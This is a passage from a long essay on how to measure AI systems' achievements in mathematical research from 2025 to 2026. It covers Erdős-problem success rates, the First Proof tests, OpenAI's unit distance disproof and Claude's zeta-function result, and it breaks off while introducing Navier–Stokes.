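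A better reply to Patel came in October 2025, when the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to settle a question about a faster form of gradient descent that Yurii Nesterov had introduced in 1983. In Nesterov's method, the length of each step also depends on earlier steps, and nobody had proved that it always settles down rather than swinging back and forth around the lowest point. ChatGPT's proofs kept failing, but some contained useful steps, and Ryu put the correct parts into the next prompt. He had a proof of a simpler version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full proof took a few more days. Ryu, who later joined OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that a top optimisation journal could have published the result even without the AI component. The theorem was new, but the model had little autonomy because Ryu decided which of its steps to keep.

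Ryu's proof does not settle whether models can form new concepts. In January 2026, Zahavy still argued in *LLMs can't jump* that models lacked a way to invent new explanations of the kind that led Einstein to general relativity. Wolf and RAND had already asked for the same sort of achievement in 2025. But very few human scientists have achieved this either, and a model could do a great deal of good mathematics without it.

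Timothy Gowers set a more practical criterion in his contribution to the November 2025 report by Bubeck and colleagues. He had found GPT-5 useful for locating references, solving small subproblems and explaining why an idea would fail. But he wrote that models were not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem, meaning one for which the field's standard methods are not enough. Specialists can judge whether a proof needed more than standard methods, which is much easier than deciding whether a model has gone beyond its training data.

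## Erdős problems and First Proof: scoring autonomy and success rate

Single successes such as Ryu's proof don't show how often a model succeeds, because nobody counts the problems that people tried and gave up on. To measure a success rate, someone has to fix a list of problems, run the model on all of them and report every outcome. From December 2025, several groups tried this. Most used questions posed by Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on his website.

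### The Erdős list as a yardstick

Each problem on Bloom's site has its own page with a discussion thread. Bubeck and colleagues counted 685 open problems among the 1,105 listed at the end of October 2025, and the list has kept growing. Experts read the threads closely. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the mathematician van Doorn posted an argument he had found without AI, and Terence Tao replied the same day that it had a flaw. After a rapid exchange, van Doorn convinced Tao that the argument was right.

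The problems vary widely in difficulty. Some have resisted specialists for decades, while others have had little attention. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, by Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), concludes that many had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

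So "a model solved an Erdős problem" says little until we know which problem it was and who had tried it before.

### The public record

Tao started a wiki that logs what AI has contributed to these problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted its entries up to 30 June 2026, after which the wiki's editors stopped updating it.

| Category | Problems | What the category means |
|---|---|---|
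| AI standalone | 57 | No significant human involvement, no comparable earlier work found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | No significant human involvement, but comparable work turned up afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | No significant human involvement, comparable work known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | AI helped look for earlier work |
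| Formalisation | 184 | AI helped put a proof or result into a formal language |
| Rewriting | 9 | AI helped with the exposition |
| Computation | 3 | AI helped with calculations |

The entries in the first row include partial, incorrect and unverified results, and the categories overlap, so the figure of 57 is not a count of solved problems. An entry can also change category when somebody finds an old paper. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, but that most of this help was literature search.

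The wiki also can't give a success rate, because it doesn't record how many problems people attempted.

### Aletheia and 700 open problems

Google DeepMind supplied that missing number for one system, Aletheia, an agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model. One part writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, another checks it for mistakes, and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the checker approves the solution or the agent reaches a limit on attempts.

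From 2 to 9 December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Mathematicians reviewed the answers and passed the promising ones to specialists.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia judged possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct under some reading of the question | 63 |
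| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New, as far as the team could tell | 4 |

The most surprising result in this table is that only 13 of the 63 correct answers addressed the intended question. The other 50 were useless because they answered a misreading of the question, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues observed that when a question was ambiguous, the model tended to answer the easiest reading. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have removed these answers if the formal statements had contained the same misreading.

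Of the 13 answers to the intended questions, five pointed to solutions already in print and four were proofs that someone had already published. The team found no sign in Aletheia's reasoning that it had copied those four, but it may have absorbed them in training, a risk the team calls "subconscious plagiarism".

The number of new results also fell as people kept searching. The 5 February version of Feng, Trinh and colleagues' *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) listed five, after the team had reclassified problem 935 as a rediscovery. A longer paper a few days later listed four, two of which settled only one part of a multi-part problem.

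Four out of 700 is about 0.6%. This figure is more useful as a measure of human labour than as a success rate on open problems, since some of the 700 were not really open. People had to assess more than 50 answers for each new result. Of the 200 answers they could mark, 137 were fundamentally wrong, even though Aletheia's own checker had passed them.

The best of the four was problem 1051, which Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. It concerns the sum formed by multiplying each term of a sequence by the next and adding the reciprocals of these products. For the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, in which each number is the square of the one before, the sum is 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/4096 and so on. In binary, this sum has a 1 in places 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on after the point. The gaps keep doubling, so the digits never settle into a repeating pattern, and the sum is irrational, meaning it can't be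 written as a fraction of two whole numbers. Erdős and Graham asked whether the sum is irrational for every increasing sequence of whole numbers that grows about this fast, including those with no convenient pattern. Aletheia proved that it is, and people working with AI later generalised the result into a research paper.

### A search that Lean checks

In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team reported a search that needed much less human grading. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on the 353 Erdős problem statements that volunteers had already written in Lean.

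The agent starts from a file that contains the statement and a gap for the proof. A language model fills in part of the proof, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. It can split a hard step into smaller ones and send them to AlphaProof, the system from the 2024 olympiad. Since Lean doesn't score partial proofs, a cheaper model compares them and ranks them, as chess ratings rank players, so that the search can build on the more promising ones.

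The agent solved 9 of the 353, or 2.5%. The nine results cover only seven numbered problems, because the team counted parts of the same problem separately, and two are variants of the listed question. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

Problem 125 concerns sums of two numbers, one that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, such as 10 (written 101), and one that uses only 0 and 1 in base 4, such as 5 (written 11). The question, open since 1996, is whether such sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, once N is large. The agent proved that they don't. The Lean statement first used a different notion of long-run share, and the agent proved that version too. People noticed the mismatch, corrected the statement and ran the agent again.

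Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing, but Tsoukalas and colleagues note that this excludes the cost of finding which problems the agent could solve. If all 353 attempts had cost $300 each, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per success.

A much simpler agent, without ranking or AlphaProof, later solved the same nine problems, though at a higher cost on the hardest. The team took this as a sign that general models are reducing the need for specialised machinery. That seems plausible, but they tested the simple agent only on problems that the full agent had already solved, so its success rate on the whole list is unknown.

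These rates don't form a trend, even though they rise from 0.6% in December to 2.5% in May and to the 3% that Adamczewski and Bloom found for GPT-6 Astra on harder problems in September. Every solved problem leaves the list, so later systems face a harder set, and each team chose its problems and budget differently. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) later tried to reduce the effect of such choices by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures from mathematicians' own work.

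### Scales for autonomy and significance

Counting results treats a trivial one and an important one alike. Feng and colleagues therefore proposed grading every AI-assisted result twice. A letter records who did the mathematics:

- **H, primarily human.** People produced the core mathematics. The AI did minor work, such as searching the literature or writing routine proofs that the authors could have supplied.
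- **C, collaboration.** People and the AI both made essential contributions.
- **A, essentially autonomous.** The AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

A score from 0 to 4 measures how much a result matters to mathematics, regardless of who found it. The team classified its own results as follows.

| Level | Standard | Aletheia's results |
|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise | Problems 652, 654 and 1040 (A) |
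| 1, minor novelty | New, but not enough for a professional research paper | Problem 1051 (A) |
| 2, publication grade | Publishable in a respectable research journal | One paper at A, two at C, two at H |
| 3, major advance | Worthy of the five leading general journals | None |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | Of importance to a whole generation | None |

The paper at level A2 calculates eigenweights, which are certain constants in arithmetic geometry. Aletheia found a method from a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had posed the question. This result is much better than the Erdős solutions, but Aletheia made no progress on most of the wider set of research problems it came from.

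A result can get an A on this scale even if people did a good deal of the work. People chose the eigenweights question and wrote the final paper, for example. If autonomy includes choosing the problem, none of Aletheia's results was fully autonomous. Level 2 covers nearly everything professional mathematicians publish, and Feng and colleagues warn that an A2 does not mean AI has reached the level of those mathematicians.

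A stricter test was already on record. At a conference in Cambridge, the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He and other participants half-jokingly proposed the Birch Test, named after Bryan Birch, co-author of a famous conjecture about elliptic curves. It applies to discoveries, especially new conjectures, and has three requirements:

- **Automatic.** The AI makes the discovery without human intervention. *Mathematics* (2025) spells out that people may not choose the data, the literature or the algorithm.
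- **Interpretable.** A human expert can understand the discovery as a precise statement.
- **Non-trivial.** The conjecture is hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on it.

*A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* (2024) shows how demanding these requirements are. One program learned to separate two kinds of algebraic structure, but the result was not interpretable because nobody could turn the program's dividing line into a stable formula. AI also helped find some precise relations between properties of knots, but mathematicians either proved them readily or took little interest in them. Murmurations, a wave-like pattern in data about elliptic curves, came closest to meeting the requirements. The pattern was precise and prompted a lot of human research, but people had guided its discovery.

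He and his colleagues have not changed their criterion. In November 2026, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reported that no major conjecture raised by AI had met it. However, the first requirement is stricter than what we ask of people, since a doctoral student whose supervisor suggests a topic and some reading would fail it.

### Scoring problems 728 and 1196

Problem 728 concerns when one product of factorials divides another. Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing Lean proofs, settled it in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously and for which nobody had found an earlier solution.

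Tao described it a little more cautiously as solved "more or less autonomously". People had given some feedback after a first attempt, and contributors to Bloom's site had worked out what Erdős probably meant. Searches had also found similar results with similar proofs.

This proof is probably an A on the Google DeepMind scale, as long as the feedback did not supply an essential idea. It seems to deserve at most a 1 for significance, because the method was familiar. It gets no credit on the Birch Test, because Erdős posed the question, not the AI. Both results are reasonable, since the scale is for rating the proof, while the Birch Test requires the AI to pose the question, which nobody had asked Aristotle to do.

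Problem 1196, which a GPT model solved in spring 2026, would score higher. It concerns primitive sets, such as 4, 6 and 9, in which no number divides another. According to Nature, people who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. The model worked with the original wording, but Tao noted that its proof still implicitly linked the numbers to probability. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the result "reasonably interesting", unlike AI's earlier solutions to Erdős problems.

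Mathematicians then used the same method on other conjectures about primitive sets. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an agent that formalized the proof of 1196 and two of these further results in Lean. Since other people built on the idea, a 2 for significance looks fair.

### First Proof, February 2026

A problem on the Erdős list may already have been answered in some forgotten paper. Eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, designed a test that could rule this out. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) consists of ten questions that came up in their own research. They had proved each answer in at most five pages and had never made the proofs public. They released the questions on 5 February and kept the answers encrypted until they published them at the end of 13 February.

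Most of the questions were lemmas, the intermediate results that a larger proof depends on. Proving lemmas is representative of mathematicians' everyday work, but someone has already decided that each lemma is worth proving and has usually made sure that it is true.

The organisers did not grade the entries, so the scores come from the companies and from the experts who read their solutions. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports six correct solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports about five from an internal OpenAI model, after expert review.

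Aletheia's score depended partly on judgement. The team ran two versions and named a preferred solution to each of six problems. Separately, one version solved four problems and the other five. The experts disagreed about the solution to problem 8, which five out of seven accepted. They largely agreed about the mathematics, including that some steps were sketchy, but not about whether filling the gaps counted as "minor revisions". Some of the experts also had ties to Google. Aletheia gave no answer to the other four problems, so nobody had to spend time refuting bad solutions to them.

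Under the rules, the AI was not to rely on people for mathematical ideas or for help in isolating the core of a problem. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, which seems to break this rule. It also acknowledged that staff had chosen the best of a few attempts on some problems. That does not clearly break the rule, but Feng and colleagues pointed out that letting an expert pick the best attempt can greatly raise a score without showing anything about the AI. They also asked whether a proof is still autonomous if a reviewer asks the model to clarify a step. Referees routinely ask human authors such questions, but knowing which step to question takes expertise.

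### The second round

The organisers settled these disputes by running the next test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that only systems using publicly available models could enter. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten new problems without further human input, and entrants had to let the organisers publish their code and logs. Contributors described the difficulty of their problems in advance. The organisers also tried the problems on several strong public models for up to 30 minutes each and kept only those the models failed to solve.

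Thirty specialists met at Harvard in June to review the proofs much as a journal would. The organisers had replaced the systems' names with animal names, so the reviewers did not know which system had written which proof. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| System | Passed, out of 10 | Essentially flawless | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, from a team mostly at ETH Zürich | 6 | 2 | $3,186 |
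| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 2 | $117 |
| Momus, from Princeton | 1 | 0 | $1,014 |

At least one system gave a passing answer to each of seven problems. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system both ran mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, calling it many times and checking its work. ProofCouncil passed one more problem than the model alone, at about 27 times the cost, and server errors stopped it from answering a problem that the model alone solved. The UCLA system passed no more problems than the model alone. Technical faults corrupted Momus's run, so its score is little evidence of what its underlying model can do.

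The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether an AI system could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four or five months on problem 6, about lattices built from trees, and ChatGPT produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Problem 4, on how maps between four-dimensional boxes stretch areas, took Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work, but no system came near a proof. ChatGPT cited a theorem from one of Guth's papers that would have solved the problem immediately, but the paper contains no such theorem.

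The referees repeatedly saw a milder form of this, in proofs that gave the routine parts in meticulous detail but covered the hardest step too briefly, sometimes with a reference that did not support it. Tsoukalas and colleagues found the same pattern in their agent's failed attempts, which often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma. Lean rejects such a proof automatically, but a human reader has to notice the gap.

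ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 also showed some originality. The problem asks whether a heat equation with random disturbances can have more than one long-run equilibrium. Its three contributors had needed four to five weeks to prove that the equation can't. ProofCouncil proved this by a different route that gave a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

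Richard Schwartz wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution to problem 2 that did not resemble his own. The problem was a variant of a theorem he had published about Möbius bands made of paper. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his argument. Two of them did not cite his paper, though their proofs reused even his labels. One construction in ProofCouncil's solution surprised the referees, but no solution fully met Schwartz's criterion.

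The proofs with these uncredited borrowings still passed. In February the organisers asked for the standards of rigour and scholarship found in the mathematical literature. In June they told referees to give a correct and comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. That change made the test easier to pass, the opposite of moving the goalposts. It also made the score clearer, because the score now measures mainly whether the mathematics is right. But a journal might have rejected some of these proofs for plagiarism.

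Tao argued in August that claims about what AI can do in mathematics are too vague. A precise claim has to specify the tool, its cost, the amount of human supervision, the kind of task, the success rate and the quality of the work. The second round provides nearly all of this information. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote acceptable proofs for five of ten short research problems, at a cost of $117 and with no human help beyond a standard prompt. Ten problems is a small sample, so its success rate on similar problems could easily be 30% or 70%, but the result is still far more informative than a list of successes.

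### Litt's bet and what remained out of reach

In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025, on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He offered three-to-one odds, which makes sense only if he thought he had at least a 75% chance of winning. In *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, an essay of 20 February 2026, he wrote that he now expected to lose.

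Litt changed his forecast but kept the same criterion. He did so before AI had produced an Erdős solution that he found interesting, so he was judging where the systems were heading rather than what they had already done. Sceptics should respond to evidence this way, and they can do so only if they have written down their criterion.

The people building the agents were hardly more impressed with the results so far. In February 2026 Feng and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no autonomous result had come close to the standard of the top five journals. They attributed the successes to technical manipulation and wide knowledge rather than to what mathematicians would call genuine creativity, though they acknowledged that creativity is subjective. The journal standard is a more useful criterion than creativity because editors routinely apply it to people's work.

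In June, the organisers of First Proof wrote that finding good conjectures and definitions matters at least as much as proving things. Critics who ask for these abilities are therefore asking for something mathematicians value, but the organisers also wrote that they had no concrete proposal for testing it.

In a paper dated 21 May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote that even most Erdős problems remained out of reach, let alone problems that need extensive new theory. The day before, OpenAI had announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's most famous problems.

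## The unit distance conjecture and the summer of 2026

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly distance 1 apart. According to the mathematician Noga Alon, almost everyone working in combinatorial geometry has thought about this question. OpenAI's model disproved the answer that Erdős had conjectured.

### Counting pairs at distance 1

Nine points in a row, spaced 1 apart, give 8 pairs at distance 1. A three-by-three grid gives 12, because each of its three rows and three columns contains 2 pairs of neighbours. A large square grid of n points gives about 2n pairs.

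We can get more pairs at distance 1 by shrinking the grid. In a grid with spacing 1, a point two steps across and one step up is at distance √5, because 2² + 1² = 5. Every point away from the edges has eight others at that distance. If we shrink the grid by a factor of √5, those distances become 1, which gives about 4n pairs. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so if we shrink the grid by a factor of √65 instead, every point away from the edges has 16 others at distance 1, and there are about 8n pairs.

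Since 65 is 5 × 13, the factor of 13 doubled the count. Multiplying by 17 doubles it again, as does multiplying by each further prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. But the grid has to be big enough to contain these longer distances, so n also grows quickly. Erdős showed that the best choice gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. As n increases, the exponent slowly falls towards 1.

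Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, every set of n points should have fewer than n^1.01 pairs at distance 1 once n is large enough. In 1984, Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved an upper limit of about n^(4/3), which is still the best known. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), Tao explains why it is hard to lower. If we replace the circle of radius 1 in the question with a parabola, some arrangements reach n^(4/3), so any proof of a better limit has to use a property of circles that parabolas lack.

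### The model's construction

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model proved that, for infinitely many n, some set of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1, where δ is a fixed positive number.

We can write the grid point (a, b) as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Then 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 factors as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a point at distance √65 from the origin. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and 4² + 7² = 65. Each extra pair of factors doubles the number of choices.

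In larger number systems, which also include numbers such as √3, a single prime can split into more factors. By Tao's rough calculation, N pairs of factors give 2^N choices and the set needs about T^N points, where T is the typical size of the primes. The exponent therefore gains log 2/log T. Erdős stayed in one number system, so he needed more and larger primes to get more factors, and the gain shrank towards 0. OpenAI's model used the same primes in larger and larger number systems, so both T and the gain stayed fixed.

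In large systems, however, numbers may factorise in more than one way, which can cancel the benefit. The model avoided this with a known construction, named after Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, that gives an infinite sequence of number systems in which the loss stays limited. Each system gives a regular lattice in many dimensions, and projecting part of the lattice onto the plane gives the set of points.

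OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is an edited summary of the model's reasoning. In it, the model tries many arrangements that turn out worse than Erdős's grid. It then observes that the best examples can always use algebraic numbers, which are solutions of polynomial equations, though the number systems involved may be enormous. The reasoning had treated that size as a nuisance, but now treats it as "a source of possible counterexamples".

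People had come close to the same idea. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked for a counterexample in number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found it "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often fail. Will Sawin of Princeton points out that any fixed system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so early calculations give no sign that changing the system will help.

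### Checks, improvements and the remaining gap

OpenAI's Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof before the company consulted outside experts. Nine mathematicians then published a shorter version, with their comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, no outside expert saw the model's original output. This limits what anyone can conclude about how the model found the proof, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

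The model had not calculated δ. The mathematicians' version gave a tiny value, which Sawin (2026) raised in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* by sharpening every step of the argument. Others kept trying to raise it online, often with ChatGPT's help, and *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a public record of the bounds, lists their attempts.

| Source | Exponent of n |
|---|---|
| Erdős's grid, 1946 | Falls towards 1 |
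| OpenAI's model | Fixed and above 1, but not calculated |
| Alon and colleagues | About 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Sawin | 1.014 |
| Naslund, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 1.0358 |
| Upper limit, 1984 | 1.3333 |

*Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) mentions June reports of an exponent slightly above 1.036. These exponents describe growth for very large n, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹. The true exponent is still unknown. Sawin showed that this kind of construction can't give an exponent above about 1.243, so closing the gap between the lower and upper bounds will take a different construction, a better upper bound or both.

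### Gowers, Litt and the earlier criteria

The result met several criteria that people had stated in advance. On 16 April Bloom had put the problem on a list of his "Top 10 Erdős Problems", to correct the impression that everything Erdős asked was trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, but not a month later. In February Feng and colleagues had written that no autonomous result came close to the standard of the top five journals. Gowers now wrote that if a person had submitted this paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". In November 2025 Gowers had written that models were not yet likely to come up with the main idea for a problem that needed more than a field's standard methods. The proof used algebraic number theory, which is not a standard method in combinatorial geometry, so his assessment was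 out of date within six months.

Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof, called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of what was coming. He also told Scientific American that the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had "tried and missed something", but guessed that such cases would turn out not to be rare.

Gowers misheard the news and believed the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening thinking it might soon be "all over for mathematicians", and was relieved the next morning to learn that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

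### Three ways to discount the result

The blogger Nick Drozd listed ways to discount the result, including that it was "just" a construction, that it contained no theory and that it had no commercial use.

People had distinguished constructions from proofs well before May 2026; in 2023, for example, FunSearch's developers said that proving theorems was outside its scope. FunSearch could test a cap set by counting, but no program can count the unit-distance pairs in infinitely many sets of points, so OpenAI's model had to prove that its construction works. Alon and colleagues report that in 1995 Erdős offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof of the conjecture, which means he counted a disproof as a solution. Calling the result a construction is therefore no reason to deny that the model solved the problem.

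It may be a reason to think the solution was easier to find. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try larger and larger number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks these hints are fairly short, and guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on a related Erdős problem would need many more. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard believes that the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. This is plausible, but as Wood says, they had no particular reason to look. Choosing to search where most people expect to find nothing is part of research, and Arul Shankar noted that most of the model's reasoning went into looking for a counterexample.

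The complaint about the lack of new theory is much older. Kolata's 1991 article made it about the four-colour proof. Bloom agrees that the disproof introduces no powerful new geometric tools, and OpenAI's Bubeck said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". However, the disproof did supply a technique for other problems. Within about a week, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, had used number systems of growing size to disprove another well-known conjecture, which says that a set of n numbers can't have both far fewer than n² different sums and far fewer than n² different products.

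Solving an Erdős problem never required commercial use, so adding that condition after the disproof changes the criteria for a problem that was already solved. Referees ask whether a paper is correct and interesting, and Gowers would have recommended this one without knowing whether anyone could make money from it.

People also disagreed about how autonomous the model was. In *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, Gasarch (2026) reports that Gary Marcus considers the proof AI-assisted. Gasarch sides with Alon and colleagues, who attribute it to the model. They say the model produced the mathematics in a single attempt and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the writing. On Google DeepMind's scale, that is an A for autonomy. By Gowers's judgement, the proof would also rate at least a 3 for significance, a level none of Aletheia's results had reached.

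Wood also objected that the model's paper did not credit closely related earlier ideas, which would be malpractice by a person who knew of them. Another of Wood's objections was that one success does not show how often models' claimed proofs have been wrong.

### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. Willison (2026) quotes the company's description of the problems: "no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

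One result determines how large a shape without dents can be if its centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, the maximum area is 4.5, which is the area of the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The model found the maximum volume in every dimension, confirming the value Eugène Ehrhart had conjectured.

Another result is about colouring the lines between every pair of points in a set so that no triangle has sides of a single colour. With two colours, this is possible for five points but not six. The model proved that the maximum number of points grows faster than any exponential function of the number of colours.

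The first result is a proof about every shape of a certain kind, while the second gives a lower limit, like the unit distance construction. The ten also include new upper limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. "Just a construction" therefore does not describe the August results as a group. In May, Gowers had bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

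People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript is 249 pages long and that the Lean proofs contain no gaps.

Accounts of the cost differ. Willison understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but OpenAI's page gives roughly $2,000 as the total cost of the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) needed to solve "these problems". That is about $200 per problem on average. The figure is based on the prices of another model, Sol, and covers only finding the solutions, not the work on the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

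OpenAI called the ten successes "a selection" and did not report how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Willison noticed this at once, and Epoch AI later wrote that AI companies had disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. The best available comparison is GPT-6 Astra's 3% on the Erdős benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom. That benchmark favours difficult problems and requires answers in Lean, so the 3% is not an estimate of OpenAI's success rate in August. But such a low score makes it likely that the ten successes came from a considerably longer list of attempts.

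### Zeros on the critical line

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) followed on 10 August with a result about the Riemann zeta function. For a number s above 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. The sum equals the product of 1/(1 − 1/p^s) over all primes p, which links the function to the primes.

Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi. We can picture a as a position from left to right and b as a height. A zero is a number at which the function equals 0. Apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all zeros lie in the vertical strip where a is between 0 and 1. The critical line runs up the middle of this strip, where a is 1/2. The first zero above the horizontal axis is on this line, at about 1/2 + 14.13i. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero in the strip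 is on the critical line.

Each zero adds a wave-like correction to an estimate of how many primes lie below x. The correction grows roughly like x^a, where a is the zero's real part. If x is a trillion, x^a is a million when a is 1/2 but about 63 billion when a is 0.9. Zeros far to the right of the line would therefore allow the primes to be distributed much less evenly.

To find the share of zeros on the line, we count all the zeros in the strip up to some height, work out what fraction are on the line, and then let the height increase. Mathematicians had proved that this fraction is at least 41.6% in the long run. Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. The proof doesn't establish whether the other 32.8% are on the line.

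Even a figure of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because a single zero off the line would refute it, and such zeros could be as rare as perfect squares are among the whole numbers. Squares make up 0.1% of the first million whole numbers and 0.0001% of the first trillion. In the long run, 100% of whole numbers are not squares, yet there are infinitely many squares.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two of them developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to these, 30 looked for other ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments and two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". The two sessions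 produced 31 million tokens of output.

The main step derives a minimum count from two totals. For example, if some numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of them are not zero. Claude applied an inequality of this kind to an object to which zeros on the line contribute positively and zeros off it negatively. To calculate the totals, it relied on work by several mathematicians who had shown how to use a 1973 technique of Hugh Montgomery's without assuming the hypothesis. Anthropic later credited one of them, Aryan, whom the first version of its post had left out.

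Copies of Claude searched 54 papers for earlier versions of the result and proved it again from scratch. Two Anthropic mathematicians then studied the proof, two outside experts examined the paper, and a Lean version of the proof passed Comparator.

In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, James Maynard of Oxford says the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seems to provide one. In May the magazine had reported that genuinely new, groundbreaking ideas were beyond language models. Maynard's comment weakens that claim, though Claude's idea was a new way to combine existing work. Gasarch had called the line between combining ideas and inventing them very thin. Andrew Sutherland of MIT saw evidence that AI could do more than solve the specific problems people gave it. Nobody had asked Claude to improve the 41.6% figure, so it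 chose its question more autonomously than Aletheia had, although the question was already well known.

Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Three months earlier, Maynard had seen no way for such methods to prove it, and Anthropic had not expected them to.

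## Navier–Stokes and the 372 results of autumn 2026

In September 2026, between Claude's result on the zeta function and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI published a solution to a problem with an unusually precise criterion. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's proof lets an outside force act on the fluid, and people immediately disagreed over whether that counts, although the question can be settled from the official wording of the problem.

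### What blow-up means

The equations apply Newton's second law to every point of a fluid. If u is the velocity, p the pressure and f the outside force, then

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f.

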